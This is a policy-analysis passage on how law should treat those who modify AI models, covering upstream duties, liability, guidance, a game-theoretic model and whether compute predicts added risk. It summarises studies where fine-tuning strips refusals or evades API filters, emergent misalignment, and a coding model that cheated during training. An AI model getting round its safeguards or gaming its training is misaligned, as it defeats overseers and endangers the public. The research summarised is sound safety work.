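A safety margin, or "buffer", allows for the capabilities that modifiers are likely to add. If a developer thinks a model scoring 60 on a hacking test would be too dangerous, it might decline to release one that scores above 50. According to Williams and colleagues, many upstream developers already say they monitor how customers use their models, and some use buffers or test how much a model improves with scaffolding. A law would extend these practices to developers that don't follow them.

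Even when modifiers work through an API, the developer can miss harmful fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

When a developer publishes the weights, it has to do nearly all its work before release. This is realistic for cheap changes. The individual in our example removes the refusals for about a dollar, so the developer can do the same and measure how dangerous the model is without them. If the model is too dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights or train a new version without the dangerous material. The security firm's project is much harder to anticipate because it costs about $1.5 million, and the developer can't afford to try every specialised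 project of that size. The European Commission also considers very large changes unforeseeable upstream. A compute threshold may therefore complement upstream testing by covering the expensive changes that developers can't test in advance.

If only upstream developers have duties, the regulator also has nobody to act against when a modifier causes the problem. A developer could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent from doing. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by holding responsible whoever has economic control of the project.

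A broader objection is that upstream duties could restrict modifiers more than a scope test would. A developer that answers for other people's changes has a reason to forbid them or to stop publishing weights. It may also store customers' conversations for long periods as evidence of monitoring, which raises privacy problems.

Howell (2024) makes this objection in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. Howell compares such duties to making an artist liable for any offence caused by works based on the artist's own, or a carmaker liable when someone uses its car to carry a bomb. Howell argues that such rules would lead developers to release models only to closed groups they could control.

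The car comparison is weak because removing refusals is a predictable use of open weights, as the popularity of "uncensored" models shows. Product law often expects manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, and even SB 1047, which made original developers responsible for small derivatives, required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. But Howell is right that strict duties give original developers a reason not to release their weights. Most of the modifiers this approach is meant to protect depend on open weights, so such duties could leave them without models to modify.

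### Liability for harm

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, already applies to modifiers because it generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. If a hospital's modified model recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family can sue, and a court will ask whether the hospital tested the model as a careful hospital would.

Liability doesn't require lawmakers to decide in advance which modifiers to cover, and it can deal with dangers that no legislator thought of. It also costs harmless modifiers little, since they pay only if something goes wrong. Williams and colleagues add that a modifier's risks may be easier to foresee than an upstream developer's, because the modifier often knows the exact use. The modifier and the developer can also agree by contract which of them will pay for a claim.

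In ordinary tort cases, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the damage, however careful it was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. No court has yet been able to apply it to a modified model.

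Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. DataGuidance notes that a software update, or an AI system's continued learning, can be a substantial modification. The definition of "manufacturer" also covers people who develop a product for their own use, so the hospital could qualify without selling its model.

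Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer in this sense. They want "substantial" to mean the same in the AI Act and the directive, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would make the law more coherent, but it also shows a weakness in relying on liability. Courts would still have to decide which changes are substantial, and only after the harm, when the modifier can no longer adjust its plans. If courts used the Commission's one-third compute threshold, almost no modifier would count as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg avoid that result by including risk in their test.

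The original developer may remain liable too. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, several companies can each be liable for all of the same damage, so an injured person can claim from whichever can pay. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect that arose after it marketed the product, unless the cause was within its control, such as a software update or a substantial modification. This probably helps a developer that publishes its weights, because it has no control over what strangers do with them. A developer that runs customers' fine-tuning on its own servers will find it harder to argue that it lacked control.

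Proving causation is the main difficulty. The claimant may not know that anyone modified the model, and can't see what the modifier trained it on. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could presume a developer's responsibility in some cases. The directive goes some way towards this by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

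These rules don't help much against the individual. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which covers most hobbyists' uploads. Ordinary tort law still applies, but if a criminal uses the uncensored model, victims have to find out which model it was and who made it. A court may also decide that the criminal alone caused the harm.

Even if a claim would succeed, the threat of it does little to deter someone who couldn't pay the damages. Suppose a person releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but if the person owns $100,000, their expected loss is at most $100. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but the law would have to specify who needs insurance, which requires another scope test.

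Liability therefore suits moderate harms with identifiable victims and a solvent defendant. It works well in the hospital's case and fairly well in the security firm's. It is least useful for catastrophes, which are the main reason to regulate powerful models.

### Voluntary guidance

Governments can publish guidance without passing a law, and change it as techniques develop. Williams and colleagues suggest that guidance should advise modifiers to:

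- choose models whose developers provide documentation, clear rules on use and a way to report incidents
- update the documentation to describe their changes
- avoid changes that are likely to raise risk, where possible
- assess any change that they suspect has raised risk, and deploy the model only if they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level

Guidance would encourage upstream developers to recommend tests for modified models, label versions clearly so people can trace a derivative's origin, and research safeguards that are harder to remove. Modifiers could also cite it when they ask those developers for information.

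Courts can give guidance some legal force. If the official advice is to rerun a standard refusal test after fine-tuning, a hospital that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Governments can also use guidance to try out a requirement before making it compulsory.

Guidance would work best for modifiers who weaken safeguards by accident. The hospital and the language firm do not want to publish a model that helps people build weapons, and they may only need someone to tell them what to test. But many small modifiers will never read the guidance or will lack the money to follow it, and someone who removes refusals on purpose will ignore it.

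Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on upstream developers, though they expect that some modifiers will eventually need rules of their own. Regulators would investigate harms involving AI models to see whether modified versions were responsible, and add rules for modifiers if the evidence justified them. Waiting for evidence is sensible when harms are frequent and limited, but it is a poor plan for a rare catastrophe, which could happen before there is any clear evidence of the risk.

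### When rules for modifiers reduce safety

Rules for modifiers could also make upstream developers less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility with a game-theoretic model, in which each company chooses its best response to what the other will do.

A general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the product for a particular market and can invest more in both. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with safety and performance. Costs rise with the square of each company's investment, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

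An earlier version of the paper works through a simpler game with safety alone. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other constants equal 1, their profits are:

developer's profit = 0.5 × S − d²

specialist's profit = 0.5 × S − (S − d)²

Here d is the safety of the developer's model and S is the safety of the finished product. With no rule, each company adds 0.25, because any more safety would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, so S is 0.50.

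Laufer and colleagues then require the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. The developer now does better by investing nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. It loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist makes the whole investment, barely earns a profit, and stops at 0.49, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, by a quarter at the bottom of that range.

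The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist only: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist only: 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer only: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
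| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the weak rule for the specialist reduces safety. A strong rule for the specialist doubles safety but takes all the specialist's profit. Rules that bind both companies at suitable levels double safety, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company wants the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless the law makes it binding.

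The full version of the paper proves that the backfiring effect is common within its model, which includes performance. If both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak rule that binds only the specialist and reduces safety. In simulations, the effect also occurs when the companies can bargain over how to divide the revenue. It never occurs when the rule binds only the developer.

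This supports putting duties on upstream developers first, but not exempting modifiers altogether. In the example, the developer would abandon the project if it alone had to meet a minimum above about 0.68, so a rule for the developer alone can't raise final safety above about 0.93, but rules for both the developer and the modifier can.

The model also leaves out the modifiers who cause the most concern. It assumes that the specialist can't make the product less safe than the version it received, so nobody in the model can remove refusals, on purpose or by accident. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can weaken safety, especially when the weights are open, and leave this to later research. The model also assumes that the companies know each other's costs, that customers pay for safety, and that nobody breaks the rules.

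A result of this kind can show that a minimum standard may reduce safety, and how, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model, since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not measure any existing law. The EU already regulates upstream developers, so its one-third rule adds to their duties rather than replacing them. A scope test that covered only a few modifiers would also give a developer little reason to cut back on safety, because its other customers would still want a safe model. The danger is greater if lawmakers impose light duties on modifiers in general and few on the companies that supply them. Regulators could check for the effect by comparing upstream developers' safety spending and test results before and after such a rule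 begins to apply.

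## Does the compute spent on a modification predict the added risk?

A compute threshold for modifiers could cover the changes that use a lot of compute and that upstream developers can't test in advance, but this helps only if those changes are the ones that add risk. Supporters of thresholds rely on scaling laws, which relate training compute to general ability. Critics doubt that the relationship holds for modifications, or even for whole models. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the link between training compute and risk isn't stable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

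A modification can use little or much compute, and it can raise risk or not, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Risk rises | Risk does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | The threshold misses a dangerous change | The threshold rightly leaves the modifier alone |
| Much compute | The threshold rightly covers the modifier | The threshold burdens a harmless modifier |

Harmless modifications that use little compute are probably by far the most common kind. A compute threshold correctly exempts them, but this is poor evidence for the threshold because a rule that covered nobody would exempt them too.

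### Safeguards lost for almost no compute

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, on a public set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of harmful replies rose from under 6% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2. One pass through the data takes less than 0.001% of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 2. Fine-tuning intended to remove the safety training raised the share much more, and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

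Those models are old, and developers have since put more work into safety training, but it can still be deliberately removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before release. This cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and its score on a hard science benchmark held up.

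Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour in ways that a refusal test would miss. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The new model still refused most harmful requests, but on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions.

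In "Emergent Misalignment," two fine-tuning runs used nearly the same amount of compute, but only one produced a misaligned model. Both runs trained a copy of the same model on the same insecure code. For the control run, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for the code for a security class, and that copy behaved normally. A regulator who saw only the FLOP figures could not have told the two models apart.

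In a follow-up, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The added danger is harder to judge. A chatbot that praises tyranny in a test is worrying, but removing refusals from a capable model, as the individual in our example does, probably helps an attacker more.

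### New abilities for little compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys cheap ways to improve a finished model. It reports each improvement's compute-equivalent gain as a ratio. A gain of 5 means that developers would have needed five times the original training compute to reach the same score by ordinary training alone.

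The figures come from other researchers' results and are often only lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from fine-tuning is equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

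| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Learning to browse the web (WebGPT) | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 |
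| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues could estimate exceed 5, and many exceed 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. None of the changes in the table would reach a threshold of 15%, let alone one third. Compute also doesn't rank the changes well by gain, since the cleaned scientific text took 100 times as large a share of compute as Toolformer's training and brought a smaller gain in science.

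These figures need some caution. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than their tools, but the method attributes the whole performance gap to the tools. A large gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains on others. Instruction training, for instance, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into models before release, so a modifier can't get the same gains by adding them again.

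Small amounts of compute continued to produce large gains after 2023. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 57%, including a small boost from making it think for longer. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the training used about 1.2×10^19 FLOP. Training the base model, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, so the modification added roughly 0.0004%. A threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute would be about 100,000 times what this modification used.

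Compare Meditron-70B, a medical model that Chen, Hernández-Cano and colleagues released in 2023. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 on 48.1 billion tokens, mostly medical papers and guidelines. Llama 2 had seen 2 trillion tokens, so the share is

48.1 billion / 2 trillion ≈ 2.4%

That is about 2×10^22 FLOP, well over a thousand times what s1 used. Averaged over medical benchmarks, Meditron scored about 3 percentage points higher than a version of Llama 2 that had only the final fine-tuning. Meditron and s1 had different benchmarks and base models, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that compute alone does not predict the gain.

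The fine-tuning behind s1 probably worked mostly by teaching the base model to use knowledge it already had. The worked reasoning also came from one of Google's models, so part of the compute behind the improvement is missing from both figures. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models in which fine-tuning considerably raised scores on narrow tasks using less than 10% of the original compute. They cite research that such training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. If so, the upstream developer could have found the hidden ability before release, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible. An attacker can use the ability whether the modifier created it or uncovered it, so the risk is the same.

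The clearest real-world harm from modifications that use little compute involves images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that produce pictures of identifiable people. About 96% of them depicted women, many were intended for making sexual images, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making a variant can take as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer, or roughly 10^17 FLOP. The harm falls on individuals and is nothing like a biological attack, but a law meant to address it could not use any compute threshold that legislators have proposed.

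### When extra training adds little

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b provide the best evidence against the idea that any skilled modifier can cheaply make a model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

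The biology scores rose substantially, but much of the rise came from the modified model no longer refusing to answer. On one test of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the modified model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Web browsing also helped. At finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the released model didn't refuse, the modified model still scored below human experts despite being trained specifically for that skill.

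The original model never refused the hacking test questions, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, the model solved nothing without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The model had already had extensive training in those general skills, and more practice on hacking challenges didn't fix the weaknesses.

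In both fields the modified model mostly scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model fell short of the company's "High" capability level. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known threats.

At the prices used earlier, $1 million buys about 560,000 hours on an H100 chip. OpenAI used about 2.1 million such hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so an attacker with slightly more than $1 million could reach the EU's one-third threshold and still gain little hacking ability, based on these results.

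OpenAI had an interest in the result because it helped justify the release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their training data was small and included no newly discovered real-world software flaws, and better scaffolding might have drawn out more ability. They also compared their fine-tuned model with rival open models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way. The result concerns a model from August 2025, and they expect even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continues. A modifier who starts from such a model needs to add much less.

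The difference between s1 and gpt-oss suggests that the gain depends on how much training the upstream developer has already done. Qwen2.5 had not learned to reason at length, so 1,000 examples were enough to teach it. gpt-oss had already learned to do this before OpenAI's testers started work on it. If upstream developers keep doing more of this training themselves, gains from little compute should become rarer, and compute may predict added ability better than it did in 2023.

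Small modifications can also make a model worse. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes continued pre-training on Nepali and English text, using 286 million to 574 million tokens per run. Every version of the Llama model became 1% to 2% worse at predicting English. The experiment didn't test safeguards, but it shows that training can change more than the skill the modifier has in mind.

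### A modification larger than the original training

When the European Commission set its threshold at one third, it expected few modifiers to reach it, but at least one now has. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, without naming its base model. After users noticed traces of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Cursor confirmed that this was the base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the threshold.

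Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a statement in which Moonshot confirms that Cursor built its model on Kimi K2.5 and describes Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute". For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page lists the company's own share of the total compute as 85%, or 5.7 times the compute used for the base model.

Both shares are Cursor's own figures, and the company had a motive to stress its contribution after failing to mention Kimi at launch. The shares also depend on what Cursor counted. In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the legal count left out generation and Cursor learned from every attempt once, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.25. Composer 2 would fall below one third only if the count excluded more than eight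 ninths of Cursor's compute, which seems very unlikely.

Composer 2 may also have crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters on each token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 6×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Cursor's training brings the total to about 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

Large modifications were possible before Composer. Meta trained Code Llama 70B on about 1 trillion further tokens, half as many as it had used to train Llama 2. But Meta had developed both models, so Composer is a much better test of rules for developers who modify someone else's model.

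Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The table combines its results with those for Composer 2.5.

| Model | Cursor's training, as a multiple of the base's compute | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 47.3% | 65.1% |
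| Composer 2 | 3 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.7 | 69.3% | 79.8% |

Both benchmarks consist of software tasks, and scores on both rise with compute, though better methods probably explain part of the rise. The Terminal-Bench score rose by about 7 points per doubling of the model's total compute from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2, and by about 10 points per doubling from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, although returns to compute usually shrink. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions new training methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The size of the improvement from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 also depends on who tested Kimi K2.5. Moonshot reports that it scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would mean Composer 2 made almost no improvement on that benchmark.

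Cursor also ran a cleaner test on a smaller Qwen model. It continued the pre-training with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. During Composer 2's continued pre-training, the error on Cursor's code fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training done, so each equal improvement needed several times as much training as the one before. Compute therefore does predict added ability when the training recipe is held constant.

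In Cursor's tests, reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded. This is evidence against some researchers' view that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. It suggests that heavy training gave the model abilities that a modification using little compute could not have uncovered. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which is consistent with that.

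It is less clear whether Composer is more dangerous than Kimi K2.5. The extra checks Cursor describes cover things such as instruction following, code quality and unwanted edits, none of which measures misuse. Programming skills overlap with hacking skills, and in Cursor's own runs of Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked GPT-5.4 on five tasks. Composer 2.5 also found ways to cheat during training, in one case by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. However, Cursor offers the model only inside its own product, so outsiders can't remove whatever safeguards it has.

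Composer probably belongs among the changes that use a lot of compute and add some risk, but a regulator would need a cybersecurity test to be sure. Harmless changes of this size are even harder to document. The language firm in our example is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published safety tests of a real language or medical model whose makers used more than a third of the base's compute. We therefore don't know how many harmless modifiers a high threshold would burden, although the number is surely small for now because few modifiers can afford that much compute.

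### Why ability and safeguards behave differently

The evidence is less contradictory if we separate added ability from lost safeguards. Added ability tends to grow with compute when the base model, data and method stay the same, and it has no obvious upper limit. The loss of safeguards is limited because refusal rates can't fall below 0%, and a modifier can get close to that limit with very little compute. Among modifications that use between 1% and 500% of the original model's compute, the amount used is almost useless for predicting whether the safeguards survived.

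To see how much this matters, suppose an AI model's danger equals its hacking ability, scored out of 100, multiplied by the chance that it complies with a harmful request. The original model scores 60 for hacking ability. It complies with 5% of harmful requests from ordinary users and 50% of those from attackers skilled at getting around refusals.

| Model | Ability | Danger from an ordinary user | Danger from a skilled attacker |
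|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 3 | 30 |
| Refusals removed, complies 95% of the time | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Much more training, refusals intact | 80 | 4 | 40 |

With ordinary users, removing refusals multiplies the danger by 19, while the compute-heavy training raises it by only a third. With a skilled attacker, removing them less than doubles the danger. If attackers could get past the original refusals almost every time, removing them would add almost nothing, and the danger would depend only on the model's ability.

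Part of the disagreement about compute is about how well safeguards work. Someone who thinks refusals stop few serious attackers can accept a compute threshold that doesn't account for them. Wallace and colleagues lean toward this view in biology, where they use a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from the public version. Refusals should matter much more to someone who worries about large numbers of unskilled users, and that person will find a compute threshold nearly useless.

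Some modifiers start with a model that has no refusals to remove. Meditron's developers, for example, used the version of Llama 2 that Meta released without chat training, which had not learned to refuse requests. When a developer publishes such a version of a powerful model, a compute test for modifiers comes too late, because the model is already available without refusals.

Published studies probably overstate how often low-compute modifications are dangerous. Academics can afford to fine-tune a small model for an afternoon but not to spend millions on a modification, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an uneventful run. Companies that make very large modifications mostly report how well their products perform. The studies prove that low-compute modifications can be dangerous, but they don't show what share of them are, or whether that share is lower than for high-compute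 ones.

### Compute at the time of use

Training thresholds also exclude the compute that users spend on each question, for instance by letting a model reason longer or try many times. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute while running.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more compute to run a model can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. A company with millions of users could not pay for that on every question, but an attacker who needs only one working answer might be able to.

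Results from gpt-oss show that spending more compute when running a model doesn't always improve its performance. In biology, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but scores didn't improve. In hacking, having the model choose the best of several possible next steps added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same challenge were more promising. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of professional-level challenges if it had 367 attempts at each.

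Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack worked, so one success in hundreds of attempts is enough, but someone with 367 suggestions for growing a virus has no quick way to tell which one is right. Extra compute at the time of use is therefore likely to raise risk in cybersecurity sooner than in biology. Hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would attract attention, which limits the benefit of repeated attempts, but Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid this by searching open-source code for flaws in private.

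The cost is small. If our 200-billion-parameter model uses 100,000 tokens on each attempt, then 367 attempts take

367 × 100,000 × 2 × (2×10^11) ≈ 1.5×10^19 FLOP

That would cost about $15 at the training prices used earlier, or perhaps several times more in practice because chips run less efficiently when generating text. The compute is nearly 700,000 times less than the one-third threshold for this model.

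Adding this compute to a modifier's total would not solve the problem, because users decide how much to use after the modifier has finished. A regulator could instead specify how much compute to use in testing. The security firm, for example, might have to report how many software flaws its model finds in one attempt and in 400.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody has yet modified one base model in many ways and measured compute, ability and safety each time. The Joint Research Centre's protocol, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, comes close, but it measures only ability. They also doubt that researchers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. An experiment can't provide that guarantee, but it could show how well compute predicts the change on average.

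Researchers could take an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, and modify it with six amounts of compute: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 33% of that figure. At each level they would use four kinds of data, such as everyday instructions, a new language, medical notes and software security. At the prices used earlier, the two largest runs would cost about $312,000 for each kind of data, or $1.25 million in total. For about $320,000 more, researchers could repeat each smaller run ten times, which they would need to do because the same training setup can produce quite different models.

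Some pairs of runs should use the same compute but different content, like the insecure code with and without an innocent reason. Without these pairs, a study could mistake the effect of dangerous data for the effect of more data. Another set of runs should start from a version of the model that has already had heavy reinforcement learning, to check whether the gains from small amounts of compute shrink.

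Testers who don't know how much compute went into each version would then measure its general ability, its skill at dangerous tasks, its refusals and its behaviour on unrelated questions. They would run the dangerous tasks with one, ten and a hundred attempts. A regulator could see how many risky versions each possible compute threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would cover. The regulator could also use the same data to check whether a short refusal test, or a look at the training material, separates risky versions from harmless ones better than a compute threshold does.

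On present evidence, compute would probably predict how versions rank by added ability well when the data is all of one kind, and less well when the kinds are mixed. It would probably hardly predict how they rank by lost safeguards. A strong relationship between compute and lost safeguards would be surprising and a good reason to reconsider.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not behave like a frontier model, and a single run on our 200-billion-parameter model using one-third of its original training compute would cost about $10 million. Companies that make modifications this large could help at little expense, because they save copies of the model during training. If Cursor let outside researchers test a dozen saved copies of Composer, the researchers could see how hacking ability and refusals changed as the added training grew from nothing to several times the original model's compute.

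## Precision and legal certainty in practice

People who accept that compute is a poor guide to added risk can still prefer a compute threshold, because modifiers can work out before training whether they will cross it. Supporters of a general test reply that this certainty is worth little if the threshold covers the wrong modifiers. Legal scholars have debated this trade-off between certainty and accuracy for decades.

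### Rules and standards

A rule is a precise command, while a standard (or principle) is open-ended. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) gives the example of a motorway, where a rule forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour and a principle requires a "reasonable speed". For modifiers, a compute threshold is a rule, and a test of whether there is "reason to believe" that a change raises risk is a standard.

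*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of these two forms of law. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers have to settle its content before anyone acts. A court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what someone did. Everyone who might be covered therefore has to predict that judgement, and the court or regulator has to make it in each disputed case.

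Suppose a rule costs €3 million to research and write, and each firm then spends €100 checking it. A standard costs €500,000 to write, but each firm spends €10,000 on advice. The rule is cheaper overall once about 250 firms have to check it. Rules are therefore better for frequent, similar cases. If cases are rare or varied, a standard is better, because lawmakers writing a rule would pay to answer questions that hardly ever come up.

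Modifications are very frequent, and adapters and ordinary fine-tunes make up more than 90% of the derivatives in Hugging Face's table. Dangerous modifications are rare and vary widely. This suggests a rule that exempts the ordinary majority and a standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues do roughly this by first asking whether the original model is regulated. But the rule can't rely on the type of modification alone, because an adapter that removes refusals looks much like one that teaches a model to write invoices.

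Kaplow also distinguishes between how complex a law is and whether lawmakers settle its content in advance, which people often confuse. Lawmakers could set different compute thresholds for different techniques and add a separate clause on removing safeguards, and the result would still be a rule because its content would be set in advance. Many objections to the EU's one-third threshold are objections to using a single number rather than to using a rule.

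Schuett and colleagues add that it is hard to write a good rule without knowing what behaviour is adequate. Principles leave that problem to companies, which are more likely to have the expertise. This argument is weaker for modifiers than for frontier developers, the paper's subject, because a modifier often knows less about the original model than its developer does. Schuett and colleagues also warn that companies can do too much or too little to comply with principles, depending on how much risk they will accept. For example, a cautious hospital might do far more than the law requires, while a reckless start-up does less.

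Their comparison covers what regulated companies must do. Vagueness does more damage in a test of who is regulated, because even those who turn out not to be regulated pay for advice.

### What the uncertainty costs

An example with invented figures shows how to compare the two kinds of error. Of 10,000 modifiers, 50 make a dangerous change. A numerical test catches 5 of them, and checking it costs almost nothing. A general test catches 40, but 2,000 firms each pay €10,000 for advice on whether it covers them, which comes to €20 million. The general test is worth its cost if each of the 35 extra catches prevents harm above

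(2,000 × €10,000) / 35 ≈ €571,000

This is an average, so the test would also pay for itself if 34 of the catches prevented nothing and one prevented €20 million of harm.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the general test | Extra catches | Harm each must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20 million | 35 | €571,000 |
| Only 200 firms take advice, or advice costs €1,000 | €2 million | 35 | €57,000 |
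| All 10,000 take advice, or advice costs €50,000 | €100 million | 35 | €2.9 million |
| 100 harmless firms also take on the full duties, at €400,000 each | €60 million | 35 | €1.7 million |
| The general test catches only 10 | €20 million | 5 | €4 million |
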